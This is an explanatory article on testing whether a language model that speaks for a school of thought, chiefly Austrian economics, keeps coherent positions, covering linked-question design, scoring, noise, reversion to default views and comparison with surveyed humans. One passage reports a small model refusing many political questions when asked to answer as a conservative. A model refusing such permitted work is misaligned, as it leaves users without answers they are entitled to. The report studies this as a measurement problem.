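# Testing whether a language model that speaks for a school of thought keeps a coherent worldview

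## What it means for a simulated school to hold together

A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Users can ask a chat assistant built on such a model to answer as a particular kind of speaker, such as a senator, a character from a novel, or an economist of the Austrian school. A school of thought is a tradition with shared premises and characteristic policy conclusions, whose members still disagree on some questions. Simulating a school means having the model speak as a member or representative of it. Testing the simulation means checking whether the model's positions on related questions fit together, and whether it maintains them through objections and long conversations or reverts to the answers it would give without the role.

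Few researchers have run that test on schools of thought. Most of the relevant experiments use simulated voters, partisans, philosophers or fictional characters, so their results should be applied to a simulated Austrian economist with some care. Austrian economists' own books and articles are a better guide to what would count as coherence for that school than an experiment on a model could be.

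### How a model comes to speak for someone

Developers usually make a model speak for a school with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation that the user normally doesn't see. A minimal one would be "You are an economist of the Austrian school; answer as one." The speaker it describes is called the persona. The prompt changes only the text that the network has to continue, and the network itself stays the same.

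Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model's replies as role-play. The opening text sets a scene and describes a part, often with sample dialogue, and the most plausible continuation is whatever a person fitting that description would reply. They think the model is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied the part beforehand. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a model asked to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

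Something similar is probably true of the Austrian economist. The persona may have no position in that dispute until somebody brings up bank reserves, and two conversations from the same prompt can produce two different Austrians, each consistent. Conversations can also be much longer than the prompt. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the dialogue adds to the initial description and can overwrite it, so a user may unintentionally lead the model into a different role.

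A persona prompt changes more than a model's opinions. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) treats a character as including writing style, ways of thinking and personal circumstances. These can presumably change independently, so a persona might keep using the school's vocabulary long after it has stopped reaching the school's conclusions.

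The model's default views are the positions it gives on the same questions when no persona is assigned. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model has no true voice underneath its roles, so on their account these views are not its real opinions. Their argument concerns base models, before companies train them further into assistants. That training plausibly gives a commercial model one role that it plays far more readily than the others. A tester can therefore measure the default as a baseline without assuming that anyone holds those views. Writing that a persona "believes" or "concedes" something also does little harm if it is understood as describing a role. A footnote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) mentions role-play as a framing that permits such language "with a degree of impunity".

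### Reasons to want one

Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, recounts that his early attacks on the idea of "social justice" felt like blows into empty air. He then built the best case for the idea that he could, which he thought a critic ought to do first. He ended up more hostile to it than before because he concluded that the term meant nothing. Few people are good at making the best case for a view they oppose, and a model that spoke competently for that view could do part of the work.

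Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers in the United States and found a demand for models that hold definite, consistent views. The philosophers complained that the models of the time were bland and neutral, and several described how easily they could talk one into contradicting itself within a single session. Those complaints are a poor guide to current systems, but they show what a critical reader wants. Ye and colleagues sketch a role they call the Respondent, which responds to the user's ideas from a specific set of beliefs, without caricature. Its beliefs should be consistent but reasonably open to change. The need for openness complicates testing considerably, because a persona that never changes its beliefs also fails.

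An official drafting a minimum-wage law could also ask Austrian, Keynesian and Marxian personas to assess the draft, or use them to map where experts are likely to disagree before consulting real ones. Both uses depend on differences between the answers, so the official gains little from consulting three personas if they all slide to the same default view.

### An Austrian economist and five questions

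The Austrian school began in Vienna in the 1870s, and its best-known later members are Ludwig von Mises, Friedrich Hayek and Murray Rothbard. Suppose a persona from this school is asked five questions. Should the central bank cut interest rates in a recession? Should the government bail out failing banks? Should there be a minimum wage? Should the state guarantee a minimum income? And is it acceptable for banks to keep only part of their deposits on hand and lend out the rest, a practice called fractional-reserve banking?

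*Shifting Policy Strategy in Keynesianism* (2020) divides an economic programme into a core, which lasts as long as the programme does, and a policy strategy, which changes with circumstances and new knowledge. The paper, which is plainly Keynesian, summarises the Austrian core as the view that the market economy is inherently stable and that government tends to destabilise it.

A more specific premise does the work on rate cuts and bailouts. Rothbard sets it out in a chapter reprinted as Mises Daily's *How the Business Cycle Happens*:

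- Banks create new money and lend it to business, which pushes the interest rate down.
- Firms take the low rate as a sign that people are saving more, and they invest in long projects far removed from the consumer, such as raw materials and heavy equipment.
- The new money reaches workers and landlords as wages and rents. They haven't become thriftier, so they spend and save in the old proportions.
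- Demand swings back toward consumer goods, and the long projects turn out to lack customers.

The recession is then the period in which the economy clears away these mistakes, and Rothbard calls it the recovery. A rate cut would renew the false signal, and a bailout would keep the failed projects alive. His list of ways to obstruct the adjustment, reprinted in TheBlaze's *The six things you're not supposed to do in an economic downturn* (2014), begins with lending to shaky businesses, easy money, and propping up wages. In a grimmer passage used as the epigraph to *Beyond the Cycle*, Mises says more generally that a boom built on credit must collapse, and that the only choice is between an earlier crisis and a later one that also destroys the currency.

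The Austrian position on the minimum wage follows from a premise about prices. In *Minimum-Wage Rates*, a Mises Daily extract from his treatise *Human Action*, Mises argues that a minimum wage above the market level leaves more people looking for work than employers will hire, for as long as it stays in force. Rothbard agrees in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, where he argues that the law shuts out the workers whose output is worth less than the legal minimum. This argument connects to his account of recessions, in which wages have to fall during the adjustment and unemployment becomes severe and lasting only where something holds wages up.

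So a persona built on these texts can give only a narrow range of consistent answers to three of the five questions. It could still qualify its answers, but an unreserved endorsement of rate cuts, bailouts or minimum wages would need substantial justification.

### Where real Austrians part company

According to *Against Fiduciary Media* (1998), nearly all contemporary Austrian economists oppose central banking and want free competition among banks, but they disagree about whether free competition permits fractional reserves. Selgin and White define fiduciary media as bank claims payable on demand that reserves don't fully cover, which includes most of the balance in an ordinary checking account.

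The dispute continued in late 2025, when Watts and Curott (2025), in *On the Optimal Performance of Fiduciary Media*, answered an article by Kristoffer Mousten Hansen. The exchange includes at least three positions. Many followers of Rothbard hold that fractional-reserve banking is inherently fraudulent. Hansen thinks it is honest but mistaken, because people who hold claims on these banks confuse them with money. He thinks a free market would eliminate the error. Watts and Curott reply that depositors sensibly accept a small risk of default in return for interest and convenience, and they cite Scotland's free banks, which operated from 1716 to 1845.

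A member's view of bank reserves also affects how it explains recessions. *The Uneasy Case for Fractional-Reserve Free Banking* reports that advocates of full reserves see fractional-reserve banking as the root cause of the business cycle, whereas their opponents consider a competitive system without legal minimum reserves inherently stable. An Austrian persona may take either view, but it is incoherent if it defends fractional reserves in one answer and blames them for every recession in the next.

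Outsiders tend to go wrong on the guaranteed minimum income. Hayek calls it a legitimate protection against a common risk, and even a necessary part of a large, mobile society in which people can no longer rely on a small group for help. He has reservations, because a national minimum is a privilege of citizens and implies limits on migration, but he accepts the policy. Mises, in the extract on wages, argues that unemployment benefits prolong unemployment.

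*Hayek Did Not Embrace a Universal Basic Income* (Rallo, 2019) names several scholars who have counted Hayek among the early supporters of an unconditional payment to everyone. Hayek's texts don't support them, because in 1960 he demanded proof of need, and he later compared his proposal to unemployment insurance. A faithful Hayekian persona should therefore oppose a minimum wage, accept a means-tested minimum income and reject a universal one. These positions are coherent on Hayek's premises, though the combination looks odd on a left–right scale. In his view, wages are signals that guide people to where others need their work, and a payment to those who can't earn a living doesn't distort those signals.

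Hayek calls it common sense for the state to time its public investment so that it rises when private investment falls, a page after he condemns governments that try to secure full employment by monetary manipulation. He even suggests speeding up capital projects by 20 or 40 percent in a slump and making up for it later, though he doubts that governments could manage it. This conflicts with critics' long-standing description of the Austrians as "liquidationists" who wanted governments to stand by while firms failed. *Did Hayek and Robbins Deepen the Great Depression?* traces the popularity of that label to a 1991 paper by the economist J. Bradford DeLong.

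### Adding a Marxian economist

Suppose the Austrian persona starts out against the minimum wage and ends up mildly in favour. The model may tend to drift left, or it may tend to drift toward its own default position, which is to the left of Mises. Testing one persona isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Adding a Marxian economist, who traces low wages and crises to capitalism itself, helps distinguish drift toward a moderate default from a political slant, because many Marxian positions lie on the other side of that default from Austrian ones. If the Austrian moves left while the Marxian moves right, both are approaching the default. If both move left, the Marxian is moving away from it, and a political slant is the more likely explanation.

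The minimum wage is a complicated case because Marxians may also oppose it. In the same extract, Mises quotes Marx as saying that capitalism tends to push average wages down and that unions should demand the abolition of the wages system. He then claims that consistent Marxians always opposed minimum wages. Mises was an opponent of Marxism, so a tester should check his account against what Marxian economists themselves write. If he is right about even some of them, two schools at opposite ends of politics oppose the minimum wage for incompatible reasons, and both would have to move in the same direction to reach a default that favours the policy.

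### Contradiction, caricature, reversion

Two answers contradict each other when the school's premises don't allow both. Suppose a user asks the Austrian persona whether the central bank should cut rates in a recession. The persona says no, because cheap credit misled investors in the first place and more of it would delay the correction. The user then asks about a large bank full of bad property loans, and the persona recommends an emergency public loan to keep credit flowing. Either answer might pass on its own, but giving both requires a further premise to explain why propping up credit is harmful in one case and useful in the other, and the persona offers none.

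Caricature is a simulation more uniform or more doctrinaire than the school's real members. In a second invented exchange, the user asks what Austrians think of state support for a widow who can't work. The persona answers that every Austrian regards such payments as theft and, when asked about banking, that every Austrian regards fractional reserves as fraud. These answers are consistent with each other, but they leave out Austrians who disagree, such as Hayek and the free bankers. A persona presented as a strict Rothbardian could fairly state much the same views as its own. Caricature can also appear across many runs, when separately generated Austrians all agree on a question that divides the real ones. Simulated philosophers have similarly turned out more uniform than living ones.

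Reversion is movement from the assigned persona toward the model's default views or manner. In a third invented exchange, the persona opposes the minimum wage on Mises's grounds. The user remarks that this sounds harsh and that her brother earns the minimum. The persona grants that the issue is complicated, and two messages later it concludes that the evidence is mixed and that a moderate, carefully set minimum wage can help the low-paid. The user has given no argument about wages and employment, and the persona has given no Austrian reason for changing its mind. The tester knows that the persona flipped, meaning that it changed sides, but can tell whether it reverted only by comparing its new position with what the same model answers without a persona.

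A test for one of these failures can miss the others or even reward them. A persona that reverts on all five questions may still give a consistent set of moderate opinions. A caricature may change its answers less under pushback than a faithful simulation would, because it leaves out the school's doubts and internal disputes.

### Two opposite things called persona drift

Persona drift is a gradual change in a persona's positions or manner over a conversation, but researchers use the term for movements in opposite directions. Some mean that an assigned character slides back into the default assistant, as the Austrian does in the exchange about the minimum wage. This is the failure to measure in a simulated school. Others mean that the default assistant slides into another character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the term this way, and lists requests to write in a particular voice among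 the triggers. In this second sense, an Austrian persona that stays thoroughly Austrian may count as having drifted, and a technique that holds a model to its assistant character could plausibly make an assigned school harder to sustain.

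## Writing linked questions and scoring the answers

To catch any of these failures, a tester needs a fixed set of questions and a record of which answers the school allows together. Questions are linked when their answers constrain one another, given the school's premises. The tester should write down the links before reading any of the model's answers, because someone who wants to reconcile two positions afterwards can nearly always find a way.

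### Mapping the school

The political theorist Michael Freeden treats an ideology as a network of concepts, some more central than others and each understood in a specific way. Asghari and Biały apply this idea to language models in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*. In their examples, freedom and progress are central to liberalism, and tradition and gradual change are central to conservatism. A network suits a school of thought because the reasons matter as much as the verdicts. Two economists may both oppose bailouts, one because bailouts prolong a credit boom and the other because they enrich bankers. Their different reasons may well lead them to disagree about the next question.

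A map of Austrian economics would link its theory of credit booms to its positions on rate cuts and bailouts, and its view of wages as signals to its position on the minimum wage. Fractional-reserve banking and a guaranteed minimum income would go on the list of disputed questions.

Texts show which premise a conclusion rests on, and surveys of members show how many of them accept it. A survey can also correct the impression left by the school's most quotable author. Where no survey exists, two or three people who know the school can independently mark the combinations of answers that its premises rule out, and the tester can drop any combination on which they disagree. They will disagree on some. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024), three annotators with a background in political science had the easier job of labelling which broad policy a statement supports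 or opposes. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from 0.88 for restrictive migration policy to 0.58 for law and order.

### Five kinds of question

| Kind | Example for an Austrian persona | The link breaks if the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Should the central bank cut interest rates in a recession? / In a downturn, is it right for the central bank to lower rates? | gives different answers |
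| Negation | The government should rescue failing banks. / The government should not rescue failing banks. | agrees with both or rejects both |
| General principle and particular case | Does a minimum wage above the market level cost some workers their jobs? / A city sets a minimum of $25 an hour for hotel cleaners, who now earn $17. Will some lose their jobs? | affirms the principle and denies the case without naming a relevant difference |
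| Two policies resting on one premise | Should the central bank cut rates in a recession? / Should it lend to an insolvent bank to keep credit flowing? | rejects the rate cut because cheap credit misleads investors, then supports the loan |
| Two premises in conflict | Should the law forbid banks to lend out money that depositors can withdraw at any time? | settles the conflict one way here and the opposite way elsewhere |

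Writing **paraphrases and negations** requires no knowledge of the school, so researchers have tested these most. Ceron and colleagues took 239 policy statements from online questionnaires that match voters with parties in seven European countries. Each statement got three paraphrases, a version with an explicit "not", and a semantic opposite, which reverses the meaning by changing a word or two (for a statement supporting bank bailouts, this could be "let failing banks close"). The six models answered without a political persona, so the results describe their default views.

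On paraphrases, the largest open model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, reached a kappa of 0.89, and six students who answered a sample of the same statements reached 0.90. Both did worse on negations. A consistent speaker reverses the answer when a statement is negated, so kappa should be strongly negative. It was −0.69 for the students and −0.36 for the model.

Kappa is awkward for that test, though, because it reaches −1 only when the speaker agrees with exactly half of the statements. Someone who agrees with 70% of them and reverses every answer scores about −0.72, so the students may have been close to perfect, and part of the gap between them and the models may reflect how often each group tends to agree. The plain share of reversed answers is easier to interpret. Ceron and colleagues also counted how many statements passed each test, and by that count the two smallest of the six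 models, all now obsolete, did no better on negation than random answers.

Newer models seem to answer reversed questions more consistently. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 disputed issues such as Kashmir and China's rule over Tibet, again without a persona. Reversing the question changed the majority stance in 27 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, and never for GPT-4o or DeepSeek. The stance held in 118 of the 216 combinations across all the methods tested, which included brief arguments and translation into local languages.

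But some of their reversed questions aren't real opposites. They pair "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis, and a person can say yes to both without contradiction. The same mistake is easy to make with economics. Hayek would probably have said yes to both "Should the state help the unemployed?" and "Should people support themselves?", even though they look like opposites.

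**A general principle and a particular case** test whether the persona can apply a premise as well as recite it. The case has to include the fact that brings it under the principle, so the hotel cleaners in the table currently earn less than the new minimum. The case should also be new, because the model may repeat a published verdict on a famous historical episode.

Asghari and Biały designed their experiment around that worry. It comes closest to a direct test of named schools, and comparable tests of economic schools are hard to find. They described a world of sentient geometric shapes in which shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses its angles. They asked seven models how to make that world just according to John Rawls, and then according to Robert Nozick. Rawls was a liberal egalitarian who allowed inequalities only if there was fair equality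 of opportunity and the inequalities most benefited the worst off. Nozick was a libertarian who held that any distribution is just if people acquired and transferred their holdings justly.

The two researchers graded the answers as they would grade student essays, for recall of the theory, application to the new case, and reflection on the answer. Only one model, QwQ-32B-preview, did well on all three for both philosophers. Two small models attributed Rawls's principles to Nozick. A somewhat larger one, Gemma-2-27B, recalled Nozick's theory poorly but still applied it correctly, so a tester shouldn't skip the cases when a model recalls the theory poorly.

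Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied Nozick correctly but offered proposals for Rawls that weren't specifically Rawlsian. A model speaking for a school can fail in the same way, by giving answers that broadly fit the tradition but aren't specific to it. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The experiment also asked what a philosopher would recommend, rather than having the model speak as a follower, and it posed only one case per philosopher. It therefore shows competence with a theory but provides little evidence about coherence across many answers.

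For small schools, it is worth measuring the perplexity of the school's texts before the test, as Asghari and Biały did with passages from Rawls and Nozick. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and a low value suggests that the passage, or many like it, was in the training data. Most of the models they could measure had lower perplexity on Rawls's best-known passage than on Nozick's, and also applied Rawls better overall. A persona from an obscure school may therefore fail because the model was trained on too little of the school's writing.

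Questions about **two policies that rest on one premise** are central to the test and require the most judgment. A shortcut is to ask several questions about one topic and count how similar the answers are. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) did this with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. GPT-4 generated most of the dataset. The paper compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. The models it tested had no persona either.

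To score a set of answers, the researchers treated each answer as a probability distribution over the options, found the distribution closest to all of them, and averaged their distances from it. The score is 0 for identical answers and about 0.46 if a model switches completely between two options. On related questions about American controversies, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and a group of 84 people averaged 0.29. Llama 3's scores varied widely by topic, with scores near 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia.

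The comparison slightly favors the models because people gave one definite answer per question, whereas a model that goes from 55% "support" on one question to 45% on the next changes sides with almost no effect on its score. Two questions on the same topic also need not be linked. Moore and colleagues point out that someone can oppose euthanasia morally and still want it legal. Linked questions can also cover different topics, such as interest rates and bank rescues.

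Questions about **conflicts between premises** have no single correct answer. On bank reserves, freedom of contract is a reason for an Austrian economist to let banks and depositors make their own agreements, while the Austrian theory of credit booms is a reason to stop banks from lending out deposits. The tester scores whether the persona recognises both reasons, records which one it gives up, and scores whether its other answers fit that choice.

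### Asking the questions

The tester should ask each question in a new conversation. If the model has just rejected a rate cut, it can match its answer on bailouts to that earlier answer, and the tester learns little about what the system prompt determines on its own.

On questions that Austrian economists dispute, though, using fresh conversations can wrongly make the persona look inconsistent, because the model may answer from a different, internally consistent Austrian position each time. For such pairs, the tester can name the branch in the system prompt ("a follower of Rothbard") or ask both questions in one conversation.

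Then the tester runs every question again without the persona, in the same words and format. It also helps to alternate the order of the options, since some models tend to pick whichever comes first. The instruction around the question can change the answers too. Ceron and colleagues tried six versions of it, and GPT-3.5 gave the same answer under all six for 83% of the statements, while the smallest Llama 2 did so for 36%.

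Multiple choice is easy to score but unlike most real use. Moore and colleagues found models somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice. Open-ended answers also have to be classified, often by a judge model, which is a language model that labels or scores another model's answers. Alali and colleagues used one and checked 60 labels by hand, of which 58 were right. A sample of 60 is too small to rule out an error rate of 10%. Even at the observed rate of about 3%, if the errors swap "support" and "oppose" at random, the judge would mark about 6% of consistent pairs of answers as contradictory.

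### Where the default gives the same answer

An item tests the persona only where the school's views differ from the model's default views. If the Austrian persona opposes a policy that the model opposes anyway, the tester can't tell whether the system prompt had any effect or whether the model later reverts to its default. Alali and colleagues describe an extreme case from earlier research, in which ChatGPT's default answers correlated at 0.957 with its answers when it impersonated a supporter of the Democratic Party, so a test of that persona would have measured mostly the default.

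In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires and found that the models clustered strongly in the libertarian-left region, which combines left-wing economics with liberal views on personal freedom. So questions about wages and public spending should separate an Austrian economist's views from the model's default views, while questions about censorship may not. The tester still has to measure the particular model's defaults, since models differ and companies update them.

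Items on which the school and the default agree are still useful, but only for exposing caricature. For example, an Austrian persona that calls a means-tested minimum income theft has probably departed from the default and also taken a more extreme position than Hayek did.

The default run, in which the model answers without a persona, is necessary because a model can answer consistently without holding the school's views. If the model satisfies 16 of 20 linked pairs with the persona and 13 without it, the persona's score is only three pairs higher than the default. A model that favours both rate cuts and bailouts passes a pair on those topics as easily as an Austrian who rejects both, because in each case the two answers fit each other.

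The prompt therefore gained a net three pairs, which is too few to establish an improvement. Even if the persona satisfied all 13 of the default's pairs and three more, three changes that were each equally likely to go either way would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

Counting the satisfied pairs on each side separately reveals more. Suppose 14 of the persona's 16 satisfied pairs hold on the Austrian side, compared with 4 of the default's 13. The system prompt would then have changed the model's positions a great deal but hardly changed how well they fit together.

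### Noise and contradiction

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This randomness causes some broken links, and only the others show that the persona's positions conflict. Two simple scores help separate the two kinds.

Paraphrase agreement is the share of all pairs of wordings that get the same answer. For a question with $m$ wordings and answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$,

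$$A = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} [a_i = a_j],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. With three wordings and a yes-or-no answer, $A$ can only be 1 or 1/3. More wordings give a finer scale. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 11 wordings per statement, or 55 pairs, and there a single deviant answer lowers $A$ to 0.82.

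The rate of violated links is

$$V = \frac{\text{links whose answers the premises rule out together}}{\text{links with a usable answer to both questions}}.$$

To see how much of $V$ is noise, suppose that every question has a usual answer that the persona gives 90% of the time. (Two askings then agree 82% of the time, since both may also be unusual, so the 90% isn't the same number as test-retest agreement.) A chain of five linked answers comes out entirely as expected with probability

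$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

If deviations are independent, about 41% of runs would contain at least one, even though the persona's usual positions fit together perfectly. Depending on how the deviations cluster, the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

For a single pair whose usual answers fit, noise breaks the link when exactly one answer deviates. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the chances of the usual answers, this happens with probability

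$$r_1(1-r_2) + r_2(1-r_1),$$

or 18% at 90% each. Over 20 pairs that makes 3.6 broken links on average. The persona in the worked example broke four. Its failures may contain no contradiction at all, and the tester can't tell from one run.

Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer solves most of the problem, because it raises the chance that all five links come out as expected from 59% to about 96%. A link that still breaks is probably a real contradiction. Ceron and colleagues drew 30 answers per prompt and accepted a stance only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of positive answers excluded both 0.45 and 0.55. They then analysed only the statements that passed every test. When testing a simulated school, the tester should also report how many items drop out, because an item on which the persona gives inconsistent answers is itself a finding.

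Repeating one wording doesn't remove its effect, so the repetitions should be spread over the paraphrases. Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that is split 55 to 45 on a question then looks as firm as one that is certain. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero, and their models then repeated themselves almost perfectly.

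### Coherent or merely one-sided

Researchers often measure consistency by how often a model's answers fall on the same political side. Aldahoul and colleagues gave their models 46 policy questions from a large American survey, coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and calculated the variance of each model's answers. If a share $p$ of the answers is conservative, the variance is $4p(1-p)$, which is 0 when all the answers are on one side and 1 when they are evenly split. The models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61 and the median voter about 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means that eight or nine of the 46 answers go against the speaker's usual side, and 0.79 means twelve or thirteen do.

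These figures come from the later version of the work, which covers 43 models. An earlier version covered 31 and reported that models persuade people "even in informational contexts", but the later one found a persuasive effect only when the researchers told the model to argue a side.

The prompt in this experiment told the models to pretend to be an American voter, without naming a party or a school of thought. Answers given with and without this role had a kappa of about 0.7, and agreement between different wordings of the voter prompt was about the same. Aldahoul and colleagues consider the positions essentially unaffected by wording. That seems fair for a model's overall leaning, but this level of agreement is less reassuring for linked questions, because with two evenly used options a kappa of 0.7 means that 15% of the answers differ.

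A low variance is poor evidence of coherence in a school. Hayek's positions on the minimum wage and the minimum income raise it, and complete reversion may lower it. Ceron and colleagues run into a similar difficulty. They distinguish a political bias, which needs only a reliable preference on a policy, from a worldview, which also needs consistency within and across policies. For each policy area they compute

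$$\text{stance} = \frac{\text{agreements with the policy}}{\text{statements that favour it}} - \frac{\text{disagreements with it}}{\text{statements that oppose it}},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The larger models supported environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, and they had no consistent stance on migration. Ceron and colleagues count the combination of welfare and law and order as a degree of inconsistency because parties usually divide over it. No premise forbids it, though, and plenty of voters hold it. The missing stance on migration is better evidence of incoherence, since there the answers conflict within one policy area.

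The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Moore and colleagues found base models, which have had no training as assistants, more consistent than the finished versions, while Aldahoul and colleagues found the opposite. Both results can be true because the two studies measured consistency differently. Moore and colleagues compared probabilities within a topic, a method that gives noncommittal models high scores. Aldahoul and colleagues counted which side a model took across topics, so a model with an even mix of sides would score low.

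Aldahoul and colleagues also had the models vote on 1,221 bills in Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases. With answers coded by whether they matched the usual Republican vote, the median variance was 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on cases, close to an even split. They note that the political direction of a bill or case is rarely obvious from its text. Questions for an Austrian persona should therefore describe what a measure does, because the persona can't apply a premise to a bill identified only by a procedural title.

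Item response theory offers a more careful way to place a speaker on a scale, because it allows for differences between questions. In the common two-parameter form, the chance that a speaker at position $\theta$ agrees with an item is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $b$ is the position at which agreement becomes as likely as not and $a$ is how sharply the item separates speakers on either side of it. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, use the theory to measure socio-economic bias in models. It can show a tester which questions fail to distinguish an Austrian from anyone else. It still places speakers along one line, or a few, and in the survey that Aldahoul and colleagues used, the strongest single dimension explained only 32% of the variation in answers. Much of what makes a school distinctive may lie in the remainder.

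Only one of these experiments assigned partisan personas. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, told two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to answer 126 political questions as a liberal, as a conservative, or with no role. Each role came with a liberal argument, a conservative argument or none, which made nine conditions. They coded liberal answers as 1 and conservative ones as 0 and defined consistency as

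$$1 - 4 \times \text{variance},$$

so that answers all on one side score 1 and an even split scores 0. The assigned role moved the answers more than the arguments did. Both models were most consistent as liberals, even more so than with no role, and less consistent as conservatives.

When playing a conservative, Llama gave slightly more consistent answers than Gemma but was much worse at representing conservative views. On abortion and climate, it mostly gave liberal answers. A tester who looked only at consistency would have preferred Llama, even though it kept returning to its default views.

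Llama also refused many of the questions when it had to answer as a conservative, especially on socially disputed topics. Refusals distort $V$ because the calculation leaves them out. If a persona refuses one or both questions in 8 of 20 pairs and satisfies 11 of the other 12, its score is 92% counting only the answered pairs and 55% counting all 20. The tester should report both.

Kabir and colleagues suspect that some refusals come from a lack of ability rather than a safety rule. They searched both models with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into separate features, and found about 7.3 times as many distinct political features in Gemma, the model that took on either role more easily. (The abstract of their first version reversed this relation.) When they disabled a small set of those features, Gemma refused more often across topics. Two small models are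 weak evidence for a general rule. Still, it is worth giving the same questions to a more capable model before concluding that a developer has barred the model from speaking for a school.

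## Comparing the simulated school with its human members

Austrian economists disagree about whether fractional-reserve banking is fraud. If a tester generates forty simulated Austrian economists and all of them condemn it as fraud, each one may pass every linked question, but the group still misrepresents the school.

It is fine for a single persona never to contradict its premises, but consistency becomes a fault when its positions also fit a pattern on questions the premises leave open, or when every simulated member fits the same pattern. To detect this, the tester has to compare simulated members with real ones, person by person. Surveys of individual schools are rare, so the evidence below comes from simulated philosophers, physicists and American voters, and from one security game.

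### How closely real people's views are connected

The political scientist Philip Converse used the word "constraint" for how well a person's position on one issue predicts their positions on others. He argued in 1964 that most citizens have little of it and that the politically engaged have the most. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) start from this account in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They also cite later work that attributes part of the apparent instability of public opinion to measurement error. For example, someone whose opinion hasn't changed can answer a vague question differently when asked again.

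Researchers usually measure constraint by correlating answers across people. The correlation between two questions is 1 or −1 if a straight line exactly predicts people's answers to one from their answers to the other, and 0 if a straight line doesn't help predict them.

An economist who has written about credit booms for twenty years is far more engaged with the subject than the average voter. If Converse was right, a school's experts should have more tightly connected views than the public. Comparing a persona with surveyed voters could therefore make it look over-constrained even if its views are no more tightly connected than those of the school's human members.

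A correlation also requires disagreement among members, so there is none to compute if all forty Austrians oppose both rate cuts and bailouts. Adding forty Keynesians who favour both would produce a correlation of 1, but it would reflect only the difference between the schools. The comparison with human members should therefore stay within one school and concentrate on the questions its members dispute. For questions they agree on, the tester can still use the rate of violated links.

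### 277 simulated philosophers

Philosophers resemble a school of economists more closely than voters do. The PhilPapers 2020 Survey recorded the positions of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions.

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, used seven models to simulate 277 professional philosophers individually. The philosophers' profiles and published answers came from the same family of websites. Each prompt gave the philosopher's employer, doctorate, specialisations and interests, but none of their philosophical views. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of that Llama model that Shi and Haupt trained further. They set the temperature to zero, so each model gave roughly its most likely answer for each profile.

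They coded answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and calculated the variance among philosophers on each question. The average variance was 0.062 among the humans and between 0.026 (GPT-5.1) and 0.043 (Claude) among the simulations, so the human variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high. On ten questions, Claude gave every simulated philosopher the same answer. The project page by Shi and Haupt gives a ratio of 1.8 to 3.6, possibly because it analyses a different option on questions with more than two options.

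The design makes some of this gap unavoidable. Two metaphysicians with similar careers can disagree about free will for reasons that aren't in their profiles. If 70% of the people with a certain profile accept a view and 30% reject it, a model that always gives the most likely answer will answer "accept" for all of them.

Raising the temperature, the obvious way to get more varied answers, may not help much. Shi and Haupt leave it for future work. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that across seven sets of target proportions, a model gave the same answer in over 94% of calls. A tester who runs one Austrian-school prompt forty times may therefore get the same answer almost every time.

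#### Specialists who all agree

Shi and Haupt trace part of the uniformity to the way the models seem to treat a philosopher's specialty as strong evidence of their views. Among the 277 humans, the strongest correlation between any background detail and any position was 0.57, while the models' strongest correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.93.

The 277 included fewer than five specialists in some of the relevant fields, too few to test the pattern, so Shi and Haupt also checked it against the 1,785 respondents of the PhilPapers survey. Three examples show how the models differ from them:

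- **Philosophy of religion and theism.** In the survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorse theism, 60.8 percentage points more than other philosophers. GPT-5.1 reproduced the link with a correlation of 0.88, which Shi and Haupt count as a match. But if answers are counted as yes or no, a gap of 60.8 points can't produce a correlation much above 0.61, whatever the share of specialists. The model probably exaggerated a real pattern.
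- **Ancient philosophy and Aristotle.** Specialists in ancient philosophy favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason by 26 points more than other philosophers. Among the simulated philosophers, the average gap was 69 points.
- **Philosophy of biology and personal identity.** On the biological view of personal identity, you remain the same person as long as you remain the same living organism. The survey reports no significant tendency for philosophers of biology to hold it. Four of the models made them about 43 points more likely to hold it than their colleagues.

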